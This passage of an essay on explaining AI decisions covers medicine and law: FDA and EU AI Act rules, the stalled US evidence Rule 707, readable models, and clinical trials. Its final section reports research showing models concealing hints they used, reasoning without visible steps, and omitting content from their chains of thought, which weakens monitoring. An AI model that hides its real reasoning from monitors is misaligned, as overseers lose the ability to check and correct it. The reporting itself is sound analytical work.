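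Urgency limits the exemption because, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA takes the view that software intended for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review. This is realistic, since a doctor with two minutes cannot examine a list of scores and the evidence behind them. However, the guidance does not define "time-critical". The network that Brown and colleagues studied predicts death or intensive care within 24 hours, and its maker could not be sure whether that counts as time-critical.

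The guidance is more lenient about how many options the software presents. Software previously had to offer a list of recommendations to qualify. Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation where it is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, people relied too much on ranked lists, which suggests that the old requirement may not have protected patients much, even though a list leaves the doctor a choice.

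Covington notes that the guidance covers only software for professionals, not tools for patients and consumers, so patients and consumers cannot use it to claim an explanation of those tools.

### What a regulator can demand

Regulators are entitled to far more information than doctors or patients. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep technical documentation, which under Annex IV must include at least the general logic of the system, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and the "relevance of the different parameters". The last item is the closest that Annex IV comes to attribution. A provider could use average attribution scores over a test set to help document this relevance, although the earlier theorems show why a low average would not prove that the model ignores a feature.

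The other contents of Annex IV are more useful for finding shortcuts. The provider has to describe where the training data came from, how people selected and labelled it, and how the system performed in tests, including measures of potentially discriminatory effects and of accuracy for particular groups. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, for example, the disease rates at the two hospital systems would have been enough reason, even without heatmaps, for a regulator to test whether the model was using the hospital as a shortcut.

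Annex IV also requires an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret the output. If a company relies on heatmaps for this, a regulator could reasonably ask which method and baseline it used, whether the maps change when the network's weights are scrambled, and how users performed with them when the model was wrong. The annex does not list these questions, so whether they are asked depends largely on the expertise of the person reading the file. For many medical devices that person works for a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products before they go on sale.

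Smaller companies can submit the documentation in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option beyond small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones. A start-up's network can misdiagnose patients as easily as a large company's, so how useful the documentation is will depend on how much detail the Commission keeps in the form.

The regulator may need to run the system as well as read its documents. The Act gives national market surveillance authorities, which police products after they go on sale, access to the training and test data. They can also obtain the source code if other checks have not been enough. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can order companies to provide access to and explanations of the systems it supervises directly. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or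 runs within a very large online platform. The national authority would still supervise a typical hospital's X-ray network.

Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation does not settle whether a system discriminates, they can ask the authority to organise tests. This power addresses the lack of a proper bias test in the Bridges case.

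Such tests often need data that companies hesitate to hold, such as each patient's ethnicity. The amended Act allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards. Deployers, such as hospitals, are permitted but not required to run these tests.

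### The stalled American rule on AI evidence

American federal courts have no settled standard for AI output presented without an expert. When an expert testifies, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. If the expert used AI, the court can examine the AI under the same rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the gap that remains when a witness simply ran a face recognition program and has no idea how it works.

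The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same reliability requirements to the output itself. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed. The department thought Rule 702 already covered the matter and that the problem was speculative. Other critics feared the rule would cover ordinary evidence such as location data, or that poorer litigants could not afford the experts it would require. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts already face the problem, especially in criminal cases.

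In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not recommend adopting it. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side and normally requires an expert. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests.

Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should in most cases find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this with an expert who describes how the system learned and evidence, such as validation studies, that its error rate is low. The note attributes the difficulty to machines that have learned to program themselves, which is too narrow, because a face recognition network whose weights never change after training is just as hard to explain.

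If a prosecutor offers an attribution map as the missing explanation, the court should apply the draft's test for the face match to the map too, and ask whether it comes from a reliable method reliably applied. That would be hard to show, because deletion scores and the choice of baseline are disputed. Even a faithful map would not provide an error rate, which under the note is a way to overcome the lack of an explanation. The note also suggests asking whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators have access to it. Those questions would help a defendant such as Francisco Arteaga more than a map would.

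The proposed rule may well never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving it. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract reproduced in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

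Even if the committee adopted Rule 707, the rule would not cover many important uses of AI. State courts have their own rules of evidence, and the federal rules generally do not apply to bail, sentencing or applications for an arrest warrant. A federal judge could therefore still consider a risk score at sentencing, and a detective could cite a face match when applying for a warrant, even if the score or match did not meet Rule 707's standard.

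## Whether other safeguards serve better

The law allows regulators, hospitals and courts to use safeguards other than attribution. They can choose a model that people can read, rely on trials that measure what happens when doctors use a model, or ask a language model to write out its reasons.

### The case for readable models

The best-known argument against explaining black boxes comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her first premise is that a post-hoc explanation can't be wholly faithful to the model. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need both. If an explanation agrees with a risk score for only 90% of defendants, a judge can't tell whether the defendant in court is one of the other 10%.

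This premise applies best to methods such as LIME, which fit a simple model as a stand-in for the complicated one. Integrated Gradients doesn't produce a stand-in, and its scores can be exactly correct for the quantity they measure while leaving out most of what the network does.

Some defenders of explanations accept that they are approximate but deny that this matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* compares them to the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them. The comparison is only partly fair, because chemists know that the law breaks down at high pressure and low temperature, whereas a hospital has no list of the conditions under which its heatmaps fail.

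*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can improve users' understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The experiments described earlier only weakly support the claim about accuracy, because most of the improvement came from the model's answer. Using an unfaithful explanation to justify a decision is worrying, because the clinician would be citing reasons that the model didn't use.

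Rudin adds that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well while relying on different features from the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with those two factors. ProPublica's linear model could have attributed to race part of a nonlinear effect of age or criminal history.

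She also objects that heatmaps don't show how the network uses the area they highlight. In her example, a network given a photograph of a dog produces almost the same heatmap for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Developers who show only the map for the correct answer hide this problem.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

If readable models were much less accurate, patients and defendants might still be better off with a black box. Rudin's second premise is that this trade-off is often a myth, especially for tables of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. Her main legal example is a model that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

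- he is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences.

The three-rule model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But COMPAS isn't a deep network, so this doesn't show that three rules can match one.

The example does show how a readable model helps a defendant. A 19-year-old man can see that his sex counts against him, and his lawyer can argue that it shouldn't. Shorter questionnaires are also less likely to contain mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of those with three entries. A judge can also see what a readable model leaves out. Rudin suspects many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

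Rudin offers a technical reason to expect models that are both accurate and readable in many fields. A limited dataset usually allows many different models that are about equally accurate, and she calls these models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model that people can read, and the developer can choose that one. Caraker and colleagues found that the same abundance of models is a problem for attribution, because the ranking of features can change each time a developer retrains.

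The argument makes it likely that readable models exist but doesn't guarantee one for any particular task. Most of Rudin's supporting cases rely on data with meaningful features, although she also cites networks that classify images. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the bigger gains came from reading the models and correcting the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, entrants were told to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but readable models did just as well.

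In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Rudin and the law professor Brandon Garrett apply the argument to criminal justice. They claim that readable models can be at least as accurate as black boxes on the kind of data that criminal courts use. They add that defendants have a constitutional right to challenge the evidence against them, and that the state has no convincing interest in keeping its software's workings obscure. They conclude that the government should have to justify any black box it uses in a criminal case.

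For risk scores, that conclusion is well supported. Face recognition is a harder case because it works from images, and a police force might be able to show that no readable system is as accurate. The force would still have to make the comparison, which Rudin also wants regulation to require. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone selling a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This would be easier to enforce and would give regulators an accuracy figure that heatmaps don't provide.

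### Two medical tests from 2026

Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used attribution to help design a readable model for predicting who would have a fall or a related injury within a year. They used records from 220,341 Scottish patients aged 50 or over. Their final model was a Cox model, a standard tool for survival data that multiplies a baseline risk by a factor for each of the patient's characteristics.

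They first trained a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read, and computed SHAP scores for it. They used the scores to recommend which features the Cox model should leave out, which it should fit with a curve instead of a straight line, and which it should let change each other's effects. For example, the final model lets the effect of a past stroke vary with age.

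The C-index rose from 0.715 for the original Cox model to 0.719 for the revised one. The index is the chance that, of two comparable patients, the one who falls sooner has the higher predicted risk, so the revised model ranked about four more pairs in every thousand correctly. When the researchers started with all 409 available features, the index rose more, from 0.713 to 0.722, and the number of adjustable values in the model fell from 423 to 129.

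These figures compare one readable model with another, so they don't test Rudin's claim that readable models can match black boxes. They do suggest a safer use for attribution. If SHAP gives a bad recommendation here, the revised model will probably do worse on the patients held back for testing, and no doctor has to judge the scores at a bedside. But even the smaller model has 70 adjustable values, and Rudin notes that people can handle only about seven items at once, so a doctor could trace how the model reached one patient's risk but couldn't keep the whole model in mind.

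Diagnosing lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells, offers a closer test of Rudin's claim. Laboratories use flow cytometry to measure markers on individual cells. FlowXAI is a system that reports the grounds for each diagnosis and how far to trust it. In July 2026 it performed about as well as a deep network while using roughly a hundredth as many training samples. Its developers evaluated it on 19,493 blood samples and on data from a second centre that used different markers.

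FlowXAI did better than the deep network on the samples where FlowXAI's confidence score was high. That advantage is hard to interpret, because those samples may also be easier, and a deep network can also be set to give no answer when its output is uncertain. The main result still supports Rudin, since small training sets are common for rare diseases. However, each number in flow cytometry already measures a known marker, which makes a readable model much easier to build than it would be from pixels.

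### Images and long texts

A rule about a single pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist, so a readable model for images has to work with larger parts. Rudin describes a network that classifies a photograph of a bird in three steps:

1. During training, it picks out parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.
2. For a new photograph, it measures how similar each prototype is to the best-matching part of the image.
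3. It adds up the similarities, each multiplied by a weight, to get a score for each species.

Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. The network uses the prototypes to reach its answer, so they aren't post-hoc explanations. In a chest X-ray system, the prototypes could expose a shortcut that a heatmap leaves ambiguous. If one prototype for a collapsed lung was a picture of a chest drain, a radiologist could see that the network was relying on drains.

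However, only the last step is fully readable. The network measures similarity with ordinary deep layers, so it may match two patches on a feature no person would notice, such as the noise of a particular scanner. The heatmap showing where each prototype matched can also be wrong, like any other heatmap.

Long texts have a similar problem. The decision trees that Santosh and colleagues used to find irrelevant cues were readable, but they can't represent an argument that runs over forty paragraphs. Rationale extraction, the nearest equivalent for text to a prototype network, is also only partly readable. A readable model is therefore a sensible default for tables of patient or defendant data, but for chest films, faces and judgments it is still something for a developer to try and measure.

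### Trials in place of explanations

A different argument holds that medicine needs proof of results more than it needs explanations or readable models. It has four parts:

1. Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism.
2. Plausible explanations have misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.
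3. A less accurate model harms patients, however easy it is to read.
4. Hospitals should therefore choose models on evidence of their results, and nobody should require every medical model to be explainable.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) recommend thorough validation, on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere. They warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

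The comparison with drugs is the weakest part of the argument. A trial in one hospital is weaker evidence about the next hospital for a network than for a drug, because a network's inputs change with the scanner, the patients and the way staff take the X-rays, whereas an aspirin tablet has the same contents everywhere. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained, for instance, did much worse on X-rays from a new hospital system.

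The second part concerns theories of disease, but an attribution describes a program. A doctor who distrusts medical theories may still want to know whether the program relies on a hospital's mark. On the third part, FlowXAI and the three-rule model suggest that hospitals and courts don't always have to give up accuracy.

A model that is accurate on past patients can also be dangerous to use on new ones. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was correct for the patients in its data, because hospitals had sent people with asthma straight to intensive care and the extra treatment had saved many of them. If a hospital had used the network to decide whom to send home, it would have put patients with asthma at serious risk.

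Testing the network on more records of the same kind would have confirmed its accuracy. A trial might have revealed the problem, but only after patients had come to harm, so it can't replace inspecting the model beforehand. Anyone who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could have stopped the project earlier. A readable model would show this effect directly, and an attribution with a negative score for asthma could prompt a doctor to ask about it.

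### What the Swedish radiologists saw

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit for image reading in breast screening and colonoscopy, where randomised trials have been run. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. Half had their mammograms read with AI support, and half had the standard reading by two radiologists without AI.

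| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The higher detection rate was statistically significant, but the difference in the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, the trial's main outcome, was not. With AI, that rate could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, which was enough to meet the trial's goal of ruling out a rise of more than 20%.

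In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination with a score up to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10. For examinations that scored 8 or higher, about 30% of the total, the software also marked suspicious spots and scored each one. Radiologists read these examinations first without the marks and then with them. They were told to call back women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

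The marks show where the software found something suspicious. They are more like a colleague's annotations on a film than an attribution, which would divide the overall score among the parts of the image. The trial therefore shows that screening can improve without an explanation of the score, but not that radiologists can do without the marks. No group received the scores without the marks, so their separate contributions are unknown. Some of the benefit may also have come from how the software divided the work. In the first 80,033 women, AI support cut the number of readings by 44.3%, and radiologists could give the highest-scoring films a second reading.

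The result applies most directly to the system the researchers tested, which combined version 1.7.0 of the software, one manufacturer's mammography machines and 16 radiologists at a single reading centre. The researchers didn't record race or ethnicity, so they couldn't check whether the benefit was the same for every group. A hospital with other machines or a later version of the software would need to monitor its own results.

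### Why this patient, and why this defendant

A trial measures results for groups, while a patient or defendant usually asks about one decision. A woman whose cancer went undetected can learn from the Swedish trial that screening with AI misses about one cancer in five, but not why it missed hers. An attribution might not tell her much either, because a heatmap shows what contributed to the output and she wants to know whether the cancer was visible. To find that out, she needs a second radiologist to look at the old film. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20–30% of cancers found between screenings had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

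A defendant has more reason to object to being treated as an average. Even if a risk score reduced reoffending across a state, a judge would still have to justify each defendant's sentence, and the defendant may dispute the facts behind the score. Neither a trial of the score nor statewide figures can settle that dispute.

Randomised trials also seem to be much rarer in courts than in medicine. A court could run one by deciding at random which case files include a risk score, then comparing arrests and time in jail. But the researchers would have no equivalent of a biopsy, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They also couldn't tell from any count whether a sentence was just.

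Trials and explanations therefore can't replace each other. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* treats faithfulness, users' understanding and benefit to patients as separate properties that each need their own evidence. It recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. A future screening trial could do this by withholding the marks from a random half of the AI-supported readings.

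### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can generate a written explanation of its answer, for example that pneumonia is more likely than heart failure because the patient has a fever. This is easier to follow than a list of attribution scores, and it can describe how several findings fit together. But the explanation is more text from the model, and training may have made it convincing without making it an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. An attribution, by contrast, comes from a fixed calculation on the network, which anyone with the same access and settings can repeat.

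If a model gives its answer before its reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the answer. Many models now write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Each new word depends on the earlier ones, so these steps can be part of how the model reaches its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe monitoring these steps as an opportunity to detect when an AI system intends to misbehave. They also warn that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

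Researchers can test a model's written reasons much as they test heatmaps, by planting a shortcut. They add a hint to a question, check that it changes the model's answer, and see whether the written reasoning mentions it. When Anthropic did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only about 25% of the time. In a starker example, the chest X-ray experiment by Asadi and colleagues, the model described images it had never received.

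Newer models may depend less on the reasoning they write out. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes.

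This result removes one reason for trusting the steps a model writes, though it doesn't prove that they are unfaithful. If a model needs written steps to solve a problem, those steps are likely to contain much of the reasoning that produces the answer. But a model that can solve the problem silently may reach the answer by one route and write down another. Many questions a doctor asks about a patient would take an expert less than 40 minutes, although skill at mathematics may not carry over to diagnosis.

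Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' poor control as reassuring. By December, the institute found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out particular content when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models it tested had explicit instructions, so the finding doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use. Taylor and colleagues conclude in the institute's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

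OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Models that predict text better before any further training also tend to reason better without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give the model more control over what it writes. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) argues that AI people can't monitor undermines accountability.

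Written reasons can still help a doctor who treats them as claims to check. If a model's written reasons include a doubling of the patient's lactate since morning, the doctor can check the laboratory results, whether or not the lactate determined the model's answer. But written reasons don't protect the doctor from a wrong diagnosis. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis.

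An unfaithful reason can be worse for the affected person than no reason. Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan and generates the explanation that the applicant missed a payment. She then spends a month proving that the payment arrived on time. If the model actually relied on her postcode, correcting the record would not change the decision. The lender could have found this out before sending her the explanation, by removing the missed payment from the application and running the model again.
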